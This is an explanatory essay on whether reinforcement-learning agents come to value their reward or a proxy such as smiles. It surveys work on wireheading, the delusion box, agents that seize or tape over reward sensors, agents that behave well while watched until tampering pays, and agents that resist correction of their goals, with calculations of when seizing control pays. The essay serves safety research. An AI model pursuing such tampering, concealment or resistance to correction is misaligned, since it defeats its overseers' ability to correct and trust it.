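# Would a reinforcement-learning agent come to value its reward, or a proxy such as people smiling?

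## The question, where it came from and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, some process scores the result with a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that whatever it did before a high score becomes more likely next time. Engineers have used this method to build game-playing programs and robots, and now use it in the later stages of training language models. Although the algorithm determines how the agent changes after each attempt, it doesn't settle what a very capable agent would be trying to achieve after many such changes, and researchers disagree about this. Some expect the agent to want the reward itself, others expect it to want something that usually came just before the reward, and others doubt that it would have any single aim.

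In 2022 Alex Turner, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend), posed the question with a deliberately simple case. A person watches an agent through a webcam and presses a button, which delivers reward, whenever the agent does something that makes the person smile. The agent is a large neural network with a memory. It has already learned a lot from raw data before the first press, and it acts in both the physical world and simulations. At first it doesn't know that anyone is watching. Its tasks get harder as it improves, and training continues until it is generally intelligent and can work out that there is a camera, a person and a button. Turner asked what the agent would pursue from then on. He thought people were proposing elaborate feedback schemes without being able to say what this simple one would produce, and the people who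 replied to him disagreed widely.

The smiling case resembles existing research. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) is a case study of the human face as a source of feedback for learning agents, and its bibliography lists attempts to shape a robot's sense of humour by reinforcement learning. The difficulty starts because Turner's agent understands where its reward comes from, which those systems were nowhere near doing.

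### The vocabulary, applied to the smile agent

The **reward signal** is the number the training process delivers, for example 1 when the person presses the button and 0 otherwise. The **reward process** is everything that produces this number. Here it includes the person's mood, face and judgement, the webcam, the finger, the button and its wire. A capable agent could interfere with any of these.

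A **policy** is the rule that maps a situation to probabilities of actions. When the smile agent faces a bored person, its network might assign a probability of 0.3 to telling a joke, 0.1 to a juggling trick, and the rest to its other actions. Training changes these probabilities. Policy-gradient methods, the simplest family, make an action more likely in its situation in proportion to the return that followed.

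The **return** is the sum of the rewards that follow an action, with later ones usually discounted. Write r₀ for the reward right after the present action, r₁ for the reward after the next one, and so on. Then

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent begins a joke, reaches the punchline two actions later, and only then gets its smile and its button press. With γ = 0.9 the opening line has a return of 0.81, although the reward straight after it was zero. This is how an action can gain from a consequence that comes later.

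The sum stops at the end of the **episode**, the stretch of actions that share credit for the same rewards. If an episode lasts one evening, a smile the next morning adds nothing to the return of a joke told that evening. So people who imagine the agent working towards smiles in the next century are imagining that it cares about events much later than any the training algorithm counted.

A **value function** is a learned estimate of the return to expect from a situation. The smile agent would give a high estimate to a room full of relaxed people with drinks and a low one to a funeral. The name can mislead, because a value function is a forecast, and an agent can forecast reward accurately without valuing it in the everyday sense.

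**Planning** means choosing an action by predicting its consequences and evaluating them. An agent can do well without planning. For example, a policy that responds to a sad face with a joke doesn't need to predict the future. An agent that plans needs a model of the world to predict what would follow from each course of action, and a standard for ranking the predicted futures. Turner's question is mostly about that standard. The world model can include the button, the wire and the person in full detail even if the agent ranks futures by something else.

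People use "reward model" for two different things. No one can sit at a webcam for millions of episodes, so a developer might record a few thousand, note where the person smiled, and train a second network to predict those notes. That network then scores the agent in the person's place. It is a **reward model** in the proper sense, a trained network that scores an agent's outputs and supplies the reward signal. It is part of the reward process and sits outside the agent. The agent also forms its own beliefs about what makes its reward high or low, and these are **the agent's model of its reward**. Either can be wrong when the other is not. For example, the scoring network might give full marks to a photograph of a grin held up to the camera, and the agent might or might not have noticed. An agent could also know exactly what produces its reward without valuing it, just as most people know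 that certain drugs act directly on the brain's reward circuits but do not organise their lives around getting them.

### What the agent does when things go wrong

Suppose the smile agent has understood its situation and builds a small arm that holds the button down, which gives it high reward even if nobody smiles. This is **wireheading**, where an agent gains control of the reward process so that reward is high whether or not it does the task. Cutting into the wire or overwriting the stored number would also be wireheading.

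Suppose instead that the agent leaves the button alone and tells the same joke forty times a day because it makes people smile. The designers wanted good company, but the criterion they wrote down was a smile. Earning reward by meeting the stated criterion in an unintended way, without interfering with the reward process, is **specification gaming**. Forcing people's faces into smiles is an extreme case. Specification gaming is close to wireheading in Turner's set-up, because the person who smiles also presses the button. The agent is only gaming the specification as long as that person still looks, judges and decides to press, but it has taken over the reward process once it interferes with the person's judgement or controls their finger.

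Another possible agent fills the future with smiles. It breeds smiling people or builds smiling things on as large a scale as it can, and it would continue even if someone unplugged the reward button. A smile is a **proxy** here because it accompanied what the designers wanted during training but may not do so afterwards. An agent has a **long-run proxy goal** if it cares about the total of a proxy over all future time, and not only about the smile that earns reward now.

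Wireheading and specification gaming are kinds of behaviour, while a proxy goal is a motive, and the motive can't be inferred from the behaviour alone. An agent would tell the easy joke whether it wanted reward, wanted smiles or merely had a habit of joking. An agent that loved smiles and didn't care about reward might even seize the button, if it feared that further training would change its goals. The popular term "reward hacking" adds to the confusion because writers use it for both seizing the button and telling the easy joke, so evidence of easy jokes is then mistaken for evidence that agents want to seize buttons.

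### Hibbard's machines and the molecular smiley faces

The example of smiling is much older than Turner's. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed it as a safety measure in *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), a column for the magazine *Computer Graphics*. He did not trust rules of conduct such as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, because rules are ambiguous and a superintelligent machine could search them for loopholes as a lawyer would. He wanted instead to control what machines learn from. Fairly simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result into far more intelligent machines as their innate values, so that human happiness reinforced their behaviour positively and human unhappiness negatively. These machines would also learn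 to predict future happiness and treat the predictions as values, so the plan already took the long run into account. Hibbard also saw some of the dangers, and warned that a machine whose only measure was average happiness might learn to let unhappy people die.

Hibbard's recogniser of happiness is a reward model, as defined above, so no person presses a button to give the reward. He took for granted that a machine will value whatever reinforces it.

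Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, argued with Hibbard about this on mailing lists for several years. Their exchange of December 2002 is less famous than what came later but closer to Turner's question. Hibbard maintained that any robust reinforcement learner has to solve the credit assignment problem of working out which earlier action deserves credit for a later reward. He said this requires a simulation of the world, and that planning would emerge from having one. In *Re: FAI and SSSM*, Yudkowsky (2002) granted the simulation for the sake of argument. He argued that such a system would judge imagined futures by the goals that past reinforcement has left in it. The only effect of the part that delivers reinforcement is to change those goals, which the system would count as a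 loss by its present goals. On considering that part, the system would delete it to protect its goals, because it does not want reward itself.

Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, drafted a regulation requiring any learning machine above a certain speed (he guessed 10¹⁵ operations per second) to have human happiness as its only initial reinforcement value. Behavioural experts would train the machine to recognise happiness. Yudkowsky objected that a happiness drug would satisfy this rule, as would quintillions of microscopic mannequins with happy faces, and that the machine would seem to work until it had the power to replace people. Hibbard replied on 30 May 2003 that only a crude stimulus-response loop would do this. A baby, he argued, starts with simple values about warmth, milk and smiles, which become attached to a rich picture of its mother as its understanding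 grows. He wrote that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

Hibbard's reply is good, and he usually gets too little credit for it in the smiley-face debate that followed. He argues that an agent can come to value more than whatever triggers its reward. But his evidence comes from one species, whose other evolved traits may also play a part, and he gave no mechanism by which a machine would likewise go from valuing smiles to valuing the person smiling.

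The best-known version dates from 2006, when Yudkowsky asked in a draft book chapter whether a superintelligence with Hibbard's recogniser hard-wired into it would tile the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard objected in *Re: Two draft papers* (2006) that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, they can also build a recogniser that is more accurate than humans and "will certainly not be fooled". In a public note, *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he argued that the scenario contradicts itself because it needs a machine clever enough to take control of the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a face.

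Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, answered that telling two things apart is different from deciding which of them counts as a positive case of "smile". A computer can easily tell a picture of a molecular smiley from a picture of a smiling woman, because they are different strings of ones and zeros. But neither picture contains the label. Suppose the training examples are three human smiles, marked positive, and a number of dogs, cats, boats and cars, marked negative. Both "a human being smiling" and "anything with the shape of a smile" fit these examples perfectly. The examples include no molecular smileys, so they can't be used to determine which rule is intended. More computing power does not help, because the missing information is what the person labelling the examples had in mind.

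Yudkowsky illustrates this in a later essay, *Magical Categories*, by retelling a story that he cautions may never have happened. Army researchers train a network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest, and it then sorts another 100 photographs correctly. At the Pentagon it does no better than chance, because the tank pictures were taken on cloudy days and the forest pictures on sunny ones, and the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Yudkowsky also calculates that there are 2^65,536 possible black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels, and therefore 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles, which is too many for any collection of examples to narrow down alone.

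The count is correct, but we shouldn't rely on it too heavily, because it applies equally to ordinary photographs of faces, and networks do learn to sort new photographs of that kind. They can do this because every learner has an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to prefer some rules over others when both fit the examples. On familiar material, a network's bias and ours often lead to the same classifications. The open question is whether they still do on unfamiliar material, especially objects that a powerful agent has manufactured because they score well.

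Hibbard's answer was a revised design he had favoured since 2004. In it, the machine keeps learning what counts as a happy human, with people's agreement as reinforcement, and a second set of learning processes chooses behaviour using the current result. In his message of 15 June 2006 he argued that people constantly rely on shared classifications, and that a sufficiently intelligent mind would learn the human consensus if agreement with humans reinforced its classifications. Almost everyone would agree that a molecular smiley is not a human being. Yudkowsky had already objected three days earlier that if human agreement is the reinforcer, the machine must also classify what counts as *agreement*, and tiny speakers chirping approval might count.

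I think whether the charge of contradiction is right depends on which of Hibbard's designs we consider.

In the 2001 version, relatively simple machines learn to recognise happiness, and engineers then build the frozen recogniser into much more intelligent machines. The agent and the recogniser are separate parts, so one can be intelligent and the other stupid without contradiction. The agent could know that a molecular smiley is not a person while the recogniser still gives the smiley the highest score. If the agent cares about that score, knowing more only makes it better at finding the recogniser's mistakes. Hibbard's complaint has much more force when applied to the revised design, in which the recogniser keeps pace with the agent.

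*Magical Categories* also makes an objection that does not depend on the machine misclassifying anything. Even a machine with a perfect concept of a human smile could get smiles only by pleasing people while it was weak, but once it was strong it could wire a face into a permanent smile and make copies. Hibbard (2012), in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, conceded something similar about his own, more careful target. He admitted that a machine tasked with giving people long-term life satisfaction would modify them to make them easier to satisfy. From then on he called the smiley-face argument moot, without accepting it. The objection about modifying people is stronger than the smiley-face argument because it holds even if everything Hibbard claimed about recognition is true. The people whose satisfaction counts are part of the reward process, and the agent alters them. Hibbard (2014),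 in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, treats this as the problem of corrupting the reward generator and distinguishes it from self-delusion, in which an agent tampers with its own view of the world. The book's remedy for the corrupted generator is to evaluate outcomes at one time from the standpoint of humans at another, so that an agent gains nothing by altering the people who judge.

### Loosemore's objection

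Richard Loosemore, of Wells College, sided with Hibbard and went further. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), he argued that the whole family of such scenarios, including the "Smiley Tiling Berserker", is incoherent because they assume a machine that states its goal as an explicit proposition, reasons from it, and never doubts the conclusion. He named this assumption the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. He argued that a superintelligence would know that its concepts are imprecise, that its probabilities contain errors and that it has to cut its searches short. If its programmers protested that they had not meant it to tile the galaxy, it would therefore have every reason to suspect a fault in its own reasoning. Loosemore added that designers could include code that checks the machine's plans against the programmers' stated intentions. Yudkowsky had considered this in 2011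 and worried that a machine trying to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains until they said yes. Loosemore found that bizarre, because a machine that is supposed to ask before acting should also ask before operating on their brains.

Loosemore's argument confuses a false belief with an unwanted goal. Self-doubt can correct false beliefs, but an agent that ranks futures by the number of smiles in them need not believe anything false. It can agree with its programmers that they meant something else. Their protest gives it accurate information about them, but it will change its plan only if its ranking already takes into account what they meant. Checking code might ensure that it does, and Loosemore is right that a machine that really has to ask before operating will not operate without asking. But the designers have to achieve this, because it does not follow from the machine's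 intelligence.

Loosemore's argument about architecture is stronger. He pointed out that nobody had built a general intelligence around an explicit goal with a utility function attached, whereas some seven billion human minds already worked differently. In human minds, many weak constraints act together, and motives depend heavily on context. Nobody writes a goal statement into a neural network trained by reinforcement either, so his doubt about the single fixed criterion also applies to Turner's agent. But that doesn't justify his confidence that such a system would be safe, because many people are dangerous even though their minds work this way.

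### The candidate answers

Despite their heated disagreement, the parties mostly assumed that an agent would value what reinforced it. Hibbard expected this of his machine, and Yudkowsky's tiled galaxy requires an agent that judges futures by the recogniser's output. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, likewise described then-current reinforcement learners as agents whose only goal is to maximise expected reward, and which may therefore wirehead. If engineers build a planner to judge futures by expected reward, that description is true by construction. But nobody wrote such a standard into Turner's agent. The button presses altered a network, and what the agent came to value is a question of fact that the definition of reinforcement learning cannot settle. Only the 2002 message, with its agent that deletes the source of its own reward, had distinguished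 what reinforces an agent from what the agent values.

Imagine, then, that someone unplugs the button in front of the fully trained agent and leaves the people in the room.

A **reward-seeker** is an agent that chooses actions because it expects them to be rewarded. It loses interest in jokes and turns its attention to the plug. Given a choice between a button press without a smile and a smile without a button press, it chooses the press. It may want reward for its own sake or only as a means, for instance to keep the training process from changing it.

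An agent with smiles as its long-run goal takes the smile and ignores the plug, unless the plug matters for getting more smiles later. It may put up with years of dull, obedient joke-telling if it expects that to let it produce billions of smiles eventually. The dispute between Hibbard and Yudkowsky then applies to the agent's own goal, since much depends on what the agent counts as a smile.

It might instead have come to value something that accompanied smiles, such as the sound of laughter, being the centre of attention, or some feature of the scene that people have no word for. In an ordinary room, this agent would be very hard to distinguish from one that values smiles. Telling them apart would require a case where only one of the two things is present, such as a person smiling in silence.

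The agent might instead have a set of habits, each tied to a particular situation. It tells a joke near a person, pulls a face near a crying child, and does nothing in particular in an empty building. It may plan cleverly within each situation without trying to increase any overall total, in which case there is no answer to what it wants from the next hundred years.

An agent could also be a mixture of these types, or change from one to another. For example, it might act from habit early in training and develop a single aim once it begins to reflect on what its habits have in common. The results of the unplugged-button test would also be harder to interpret in a laboratory than on paper. An agent that understands how its reward arises may also understand that it is being tested, and if it has a long-run goal, it would then have a reason to behave like one of the other types.

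## Formal models of agents that plan with a model of their reward

The easiest agent to analyse is a planner programmed to choose the course of action with the highest predicted reward. This agent seeks reward by design. It is less obvious what it would do once its model of its reward includes the camera, the person and the button, or whether it would behave better if its designers programmed in a different standard.

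### When seizing the button pays

Suppose that telling jokes gets the smile agent a smile and a button press on six steps out of ten, for an average reward of 0.6 per step. The agent could instead spend five steps building an arm that holds the button down. It would get no reward during those steps and 1 per step afterwards. Over T steps, telling jokes yields 0.6T reward and building the arm yields T − 5. The totals are equal at 12.5 steps, and building the arm yields more over any longer period.

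| Steps remaining | Reward (and smiles) from jokes | Reward from the arm | Smiles from the arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| 20 | 12 | 15 | 0 |
| 100 | 60 | 95 | 0 |

The same program behaves well over ten steps and badly over a hundred, with no change in what it values. Discounting has a similar effect to a short horizon. If the agent expects to run forever with discount factor γ, the jokes are worth 0.6/(1 − γ) and the arm is worth γ⁵/(1 − γ), so the agent builds the arm when γ⁵ is more than 0.6, or γ is above about 0.903. At γ = 0.9 it chooses the jokes, which are worth 6.0 compared with 5.9 for the arm, but at 0.91 it builds the arm.

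The arm might also fail. If failure means no more reward, then with 100 steps to go, the attempt is worth making only if the chance of success is above 60/95, or about 63%. An agent that expects people to stop it will therefore keep telling jokes until its chances improve, and until then it will behave exactly like an agent that loves jokes.

If we rank the same futures by smiles, as in the last column, the arm scores zero at every horizon and the agent never builds it. Most of the remedies below are attempts to make an agent rank futures in a similar way.

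### AIXI and the delusion box

AIXI is an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter devised as a mathematical definition of a perfectly intelligent reinforcement learner. It assumes that its environment is some computer program, without knowing which. After each observation it keeps every program that would have produced its whole history so far, and it trusts shorter programs more: a program of n bits gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so one that is ten bits shorter counts 1,024 times as much. It then plans by working out

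value of a history = reward now + the best available action's expected value, averaged over what the agent might observe next

and applies the same rule to each of those later histories, out to a fixed horizon. No real computer could run this. Its use is that we can ask what an agent would do if it never made a mistake through lack of intelligence.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau gave agents of this kind a "delusion box" that sits between the world and the agent's senses. One part of each action affects the world as usual, and the other is a small program that the box runs on the next observation before the agent receives it. At first, the box passes every observation through unchanged. For the smile agent, the box could be a photograph held up to the webcam or a device spliced into the reward wire.

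They then compared four agents that differ in what they count as success and how they weight the future. The reward-maximising agent receives its reward as part of its observation, so it programs the box to report a reward of 1 forever. It doesn't have to be sure that the box exists. If ordinary behaviour earns an average reward of r̄, the agent will use the box once it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 1/(2 − r̄), which is about 71% for r̄ = 0.6. It may start at a lower probability, because this bound assumes that ordinary behaviour would earn the full reward of 1 on every step if there were no box.

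Giving the agent a goal instead of a reward doesn't prevent this. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent judges success from its observations, so it programs the box to produce observations that indicate success, provided this is quicker than achieving the goal. An agent whose goal was to see a smile would show itself a picture of one. The prediction-seeking agent, which scores a point for each observation it predicts correctly, programs the box to produce something monotonous.

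Only the knowledge-seeking agent mostly leaves the box alone. It looks for observations that rule out as many candidate worlds as possible, and it can't learn much about the world from the output of a program it wrote itself.

Ring and Orseau compare the reward-maximiser to a drug user, except that it stays lucid. It only has to overwrite one number, its reward, and can keep watching the world through the rest of its observations. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to replace what they see, which blinds them to the world. A further result suggests that this difference makes the reward-maximiser more dangerous. When the environment can also rewrite the agent's code, the optimal reward-maximiser acts exactly like an agent that aims only to keep its code intact. Ring and Orseau argue this only for a special case, in which the one possible alteration turns the agent into a simple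 program that makes the box report zero, so full reward arrives if and only if the original code survives. An agent already receiving full reward would therefore still act to protect its code.

These results are weaker than one might expect from the notation. Ring and Orseau call them "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs, and Hibbard, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), also points out that the arguments are not complete proofs. He saw little use for the knowledge-seeker either, because its utility and discounting are too specialised to help with agents that people build for other purposes. The knowledge-seeker is also an exception only under certain conditions. One, which Hibbard mentions in his later book, is that the box's programs can't generate all observations at random with equal probability. If they could, the agent could presumably surprise itself forever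 with noise.

People who work on these models nevertheless largely accept the main result. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, which builds on AIXI, takes it as given that AIXI eventually turns to hijacking its reward and therefore can't be made to solve arbitrary tasks.

### The number and what it stands for

The delusion box model does not explain how an agent would get the idea of tampering from ordinary experience. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) explain this in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, for a case where the feedback is perfect.

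In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen describes a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is, and is never wrong. We point a camera at the box, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The agent has to learn for itself how its actions change the number.

Whenever the box has displayed 0.4, the camera has recorded 0.4 and the agent has received a reward of 0.4. This history perfectly fits both a model in which reward depends on the state of the world, as the box reports it, and a model in which reward depends on the number that reaches the camera. More experience of the same kind can't distinguish the two models, because all of it comes with the camera pointed at the box.

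The models disagree about what happens if the agent holds a card with a "1" on it in front of the lens. If reward tracks the world, the card does nothing useful. If reward tracks the camera, the card is worth 1 a step from now on. Should the agent try it? Take an agent that earns 0.6 a step and has 100 steps left, and suppose that the card costs it one step's reward if it doesn't work. If the agent gives probability p to the camera model, then trying the card is worth

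100p + 59.4(1 − p)

compared with 60 for never trying it. The test pays whenever p is above about 1.5%. With 1,000 steps left the threshold falls to about 0.15%, so an agent with a long future should try the card even if it thinks the idea is rather silly.

The card works when the agent tries it, because the reward really does depend on what the camera sees. The agent then drops the model we hoped it would learn. Cohen and colleagues argue more generally that when we send a large reward to indicate that something in the world satisfied us, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied us, and no observation can refute that conclusion.

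An agent with a card taped over its lens might still be dangerous, according to an article in The Decoder that sets out the argument. The agent keeps trying to raise the probability that the camera sees a 1 forever, and it can always use more energy to guard against asteroids, cosmic rays or meddling humans. Suppose something has a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrecking the camera at each step. The agent can then expect about 1,000 steps of reward, or about 2,000 if it halves that risk, and any further reduction would raise the total again. Discounting makes the gain much smaller. With γ = 0.99, halving the risk raises the expected total only from about 91 to 95, out of a possible 100. But the gain never falls to zero, so the agent will still put any resource it has no better use for into protecting the camera.

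The argument rests on six assumptions, which amount to the following:

1. The agent is at least as good as a human at coming up with hypotheses about how its environment works.
2. It understands what it could gain and lose by finding out more, and acts rationally on this.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the model of reward that we wanted it to learn.
4. Testing the two models against each other costs little, whichever of them is true.
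5. With a wide enough range of actions, taking control of the reward is possible.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat humans who try to stop it, if winning is possible at all.

In an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen estimated the chances that these assumptions fail, deliberately erring towards optimism. He gave a 40% chance that at least 40% of very advanced agents don't explore rationally, a 25% chance that at least 35% have a strong bias towards the intended model, and a 30% chance that at least 30% would have to give up a lot of reward to run the test. But he gave only a 10% chance that every dangerous agent built by people who take no care to avoid the problem would happen to break at least one of the six assumptions. His argument requires only one sufficiently capable agent to tamper, even if typical agents don't.

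A trained network could fail the first two assumptions in a way that an idealised planner can't, since it may not contain hypotheses about where its reward comes from, and some researchers deny that trained networks maximise reward at all. The third assumption looks the weakest. Human writing often mentions making people happy and hardly ever mentions maximising the digits in front of a particular camera, so a network trained on a great deal of it might start with a heavy bias towards what we meant. Whether this is enough depends on the horizon, as the thresholds of 1.5% and 0.15% show. The fourth assumption could fail because somebody sees the card and switches the agent off, which is bad for the agent under either model. That protection lasts only while people are watching and able to act.

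Cohen and colleagues also discuss designs that might avoid the problem, though they have concerns about all of them. These include short-sighted agents, agents that imitate people, risk-averse agents, and "quantilizers", which choose at random from the better part of a range of ordinary actions instead of taking the best one. In the button example, an agent that looks ten steps ahead leaves the button alone, but it has no reason to start any useful project that takes longer than ten steps to produce a benefit.

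### Rocks, diamonds and the current reward function

Instead of shortening the agent's horizon, we could change what the agent adds up. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, work out when this removes the agent's reason to tamper with its reward. They use causal influence diagrams, in which squares stand for the agent's decisions, circles for facts about the world and diamonds for rewards, and solid arrows show what can affect what. An agent can gain by influencing something only if it lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to a reward. Such a path doesn't guarantee a gain, since the effect along it might be zero.

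In the smile agent's diagram, one path runs from a joke through somebody's smile to the reward. Another runs from the arm through the button to the reward, bypassing the smile. The designers want the agent to plan only along the path through the smile.

The running example in the paper is a small grid in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds. The reward function, which is the rule inside the reward process that turns a state of the world into a number, is

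reward = D × (diamonds in the goal area) + R × (rocks in the goal area)

where D and R are each either +1 or −1. These two settings are themselves part of the grid. If the agent stands on the square for one of them, it flips. There is also a user, and when the agent passes over the user's square the settings go to D = +1 and R = −1, as the designers intend. At the start they are wrong and reward rocks instead of diamonds. The user stands in the agent's way, but the agent can walk around.

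An agent that maximises the reward it will actually receive sets both D and R to +1 and then collects everything. To prevent this, Everitt and colleagues use an idea they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work. The agent should score an imagined future state with its current reward function, not the one it will have by then. An ordinary agent planning at time k adds up R(Sₜ; Θₜ) over future times t, where Sₜ is the state of the world and Θₜ the settings at that time. The modified agent adds up R(Sₜ; Θₖ), with the settings fixed at their present values, so it gains nothing directly by flipping a setting. If the smile agent's current function gives 1 for a smile, it gives a score of 0 to the future with the arm and 60 to the future with jokes. It can predict that the arm would deliver a reward of 95, but it doesn't include that number in the sum.

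The agent will plan again later, using whatever settings it has by then. If it takes this into account, it will predict that passing the user would turn it into a diamond-gatherer, which is bad by its present settings. So it walks around the user, leaves the settings alone and gathers rocks. The system in Yudkowsky's 2002 message protects its goals in much the same way. Everitt and colleagues also consider an agent that plans as if it would always use its present settings, even though it won't. This agent has no reason to seek out or avoid the user, so it walks straight through, has its settings corrected, and gathers diamonds.

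The agent's false belief about its own future makes it correctable. Some existing algorithms may already work this way. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning, which evaluates a situation by the best action available in it, may naturally ignore future changes to the agent. The analyses also suggest that some variants of SARSA, which evaluates a situation by the action the agent takes next, may take those changes into account.

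The drawback is that the agent is indifferent to changes in its reward function. It won't protect the function against an accident or a vandal, and if the user stood in a far corner of the grid, it would have no reason to go there to be corrected. The guarantee also depends on assumptions that can fail in practice. One is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If other people can inspect the function, the agent might have an incentive to change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

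Scoring plans by the current reward function also doesn't help if the agent can tamper with the function's input. Everitt and colleagues treat this problem separately, with a version of the grid in which the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. The reward function is unchanged and counts the pictures as diamonds. A function that takes the agent's entire history as input could in principle avoid this problem, for example by giving reward only if the agent takes one step up, then one to the right, and then stops. But anyone who could write that function could more easily program the agent to take those steps.

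Hibbard's more practical remedy, in *Model-based Utility Functions*, is to have the agent calculate utility from its beliefs about the state of the world, which it infers from everything it has seen and done. An agent that has taped a picture to its lens knows it did, so its belief about the number of diamonds doesn't change. This is the best answer to the delusion box, but it requires that somebody can read the agent's beliefs correctly. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a network that represents 90% confidence in one state as (0.9, 0.1) and later represents the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first encoding would then encourage the opposite behaviour.

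Hibbard's scheme also needs the agent's model of the world to be accurate. This does not worry him in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, because he thinks an agent with an inaccurate model has simpler problems than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself trying to dry his hair. That is true of gross errors, but it is less reassuring about an agent that identifies ordinary objects correctly and has a slightly wrong idea of happiness.

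### Learning the goal from the reward

This assumes that someone can write down a function worth keeping. People turn to reinforcement learning largely because they can't, and find it easier to press a button that gives reward when they like what the agent does. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes an agent meant to learn from the button without having an incentive to seize it. The agent treats reward as evidence about what people want, and tries to achieve what the evidence indicates.

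The simplest agent that treats reward as evidence of what its principal values still has an incentive to rig its reward sensor. In a chess example from Everitt and Hutter, the agent can bring about a neutral position or lose the game. It gives probability 2/3 to a theory on which a neutral position is worth 0 and a loss −1, and probability 1/3 to a theory on which a neutral position is worth 0 and a loss +1. Losing has an expected utility of −1/3, so the agent should choose the neutral position. But suppose it can also rig its sensor to report a reward of 1 whatever happens. It then loses on purpose and receives a reward of 1. Only the theory that losing is good can explain that reward, so the agent becomes certain of that theory and assigns the loss a utility of 1. It has manufactured evidence for the goal that was easiest to satisfy. Everitt and Hutter show that, in general, this agent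 values its plans exactly as an ordinary reward-maximiser would.

They fix this with a constraint. The agent has one set of beliefs about what reward it will observe in each state, and derives another from its theories about what people value. In an honest state the two should agree. With the rigged sensor, the agent expects a reward of 1 with certainty, but its theories give that reward only a 1/3 chance after a loss. Everitt and Hutter forbid any action that could lead to such a mismatch. Under this rule, they prove, the value of an action reduces to

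V(a) = Σ B(s | a) C(u) u(s)

where B(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to state s, C(u) is the probability that u is what people really value, and the sum runs over all states and all theories. The observed reward has dropped out of the formula. A deliberate loss is now worth (2/3)(−1) + (1/3)(+1) = −1/3, and the agent prefers the neutral position. It can still learn from the rewards it receives, but it can't plan to change its mind in a convenient direction. They compare this to looking for milk in the fridge. Seeing milk there is informative, but deciding to look shouldn't be, and holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes while looking is cheating.

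A toy model with 20 states and ten possible utility functions mostly confirms the algebra. The ordinary agent always chose a state with a sensor rigged to report the maximum. Under most settings, the constraint left the new agent only states with unrigged sensors to choose from.

The proof covers an agent that takes a single action and receives a single reward, while the smile agent does both many times. It also requires the two sets of beliefs to agree in honest states, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to ensure this in general. Someone else could still tamper with the sensor, and the agent could do so by accident.

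Everitt and colleagues, in the later paper, also consider an agent that treats everything the user tells it as evidence about a fixed, hidden reward function. Given assumptions like those for the rocks and diamonds, the agent has no incentive to distort the evidence, only to make it more informative, but it could do that by forcefully interrogating the user. The designers also have to specify how people's behaviour relates to what they want, because the agent never observes what people want directly and so can't check the specification. If the designers specified that every smile is a sign of pleasure, the agent would draw the wrong conclusions when people smiled out of politeness.

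They also describe an agent that works out what the reward function would have become if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy, and then pursues that reward function. It gains nothing by manipulating the user, since its actual behaviour doesn't affect which reward function it pursues. But it may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the fixed policy.

### When the current reward function is a proxy

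When plans are judged by smiles, the arm scores 0 and telling jokes scores 60. But the agent could instead spend its five steps wiring electrodes to somebody's face so that the face smiles on every later step. The current reward function gives this plan 95, compared with 60 for jokes, and the break-even point is 12.5 steps. These are the same numbers as in the first example, which had a button instead of a face.

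Scoring futures by the current reward function doesn't stop the agent from attaching the electrodes, because it isn't trying to change the function. It would attach them even if someone had unplugged the button. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their designs remove the incentive to tamper but don't solve the problem of specifying a good reward function. They also consider only the objective that designers set, not whether a trained network would adopt it.

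An agent that scores the whole future by today's rule for rewarding smiles has a long-run proxy goal by construction. The remedy for reward-maximising, one candidate answer to Turner's question, therefore produces another candidate, an agent that values a proxy. It isn't clear that this is an improvement. The reward-maximiser in these examples can't get more than 1 a step, so once it has the button, its only remaining goal is to keep it. If the smile agent's function counts all the smiles in the world, its score has no such ceiling, and it can always gain from another smiling face.

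The difference between the two ways of handling future changes matters more here than in the example with the rocks. An agent that foresees its own correction will resist it, making the proxy permanent. An agent that ignores future changes will let people replace "smiles" with something better, but they have to notice the problem and fix it in time, because the agent will keep pursuing smiles until they do.

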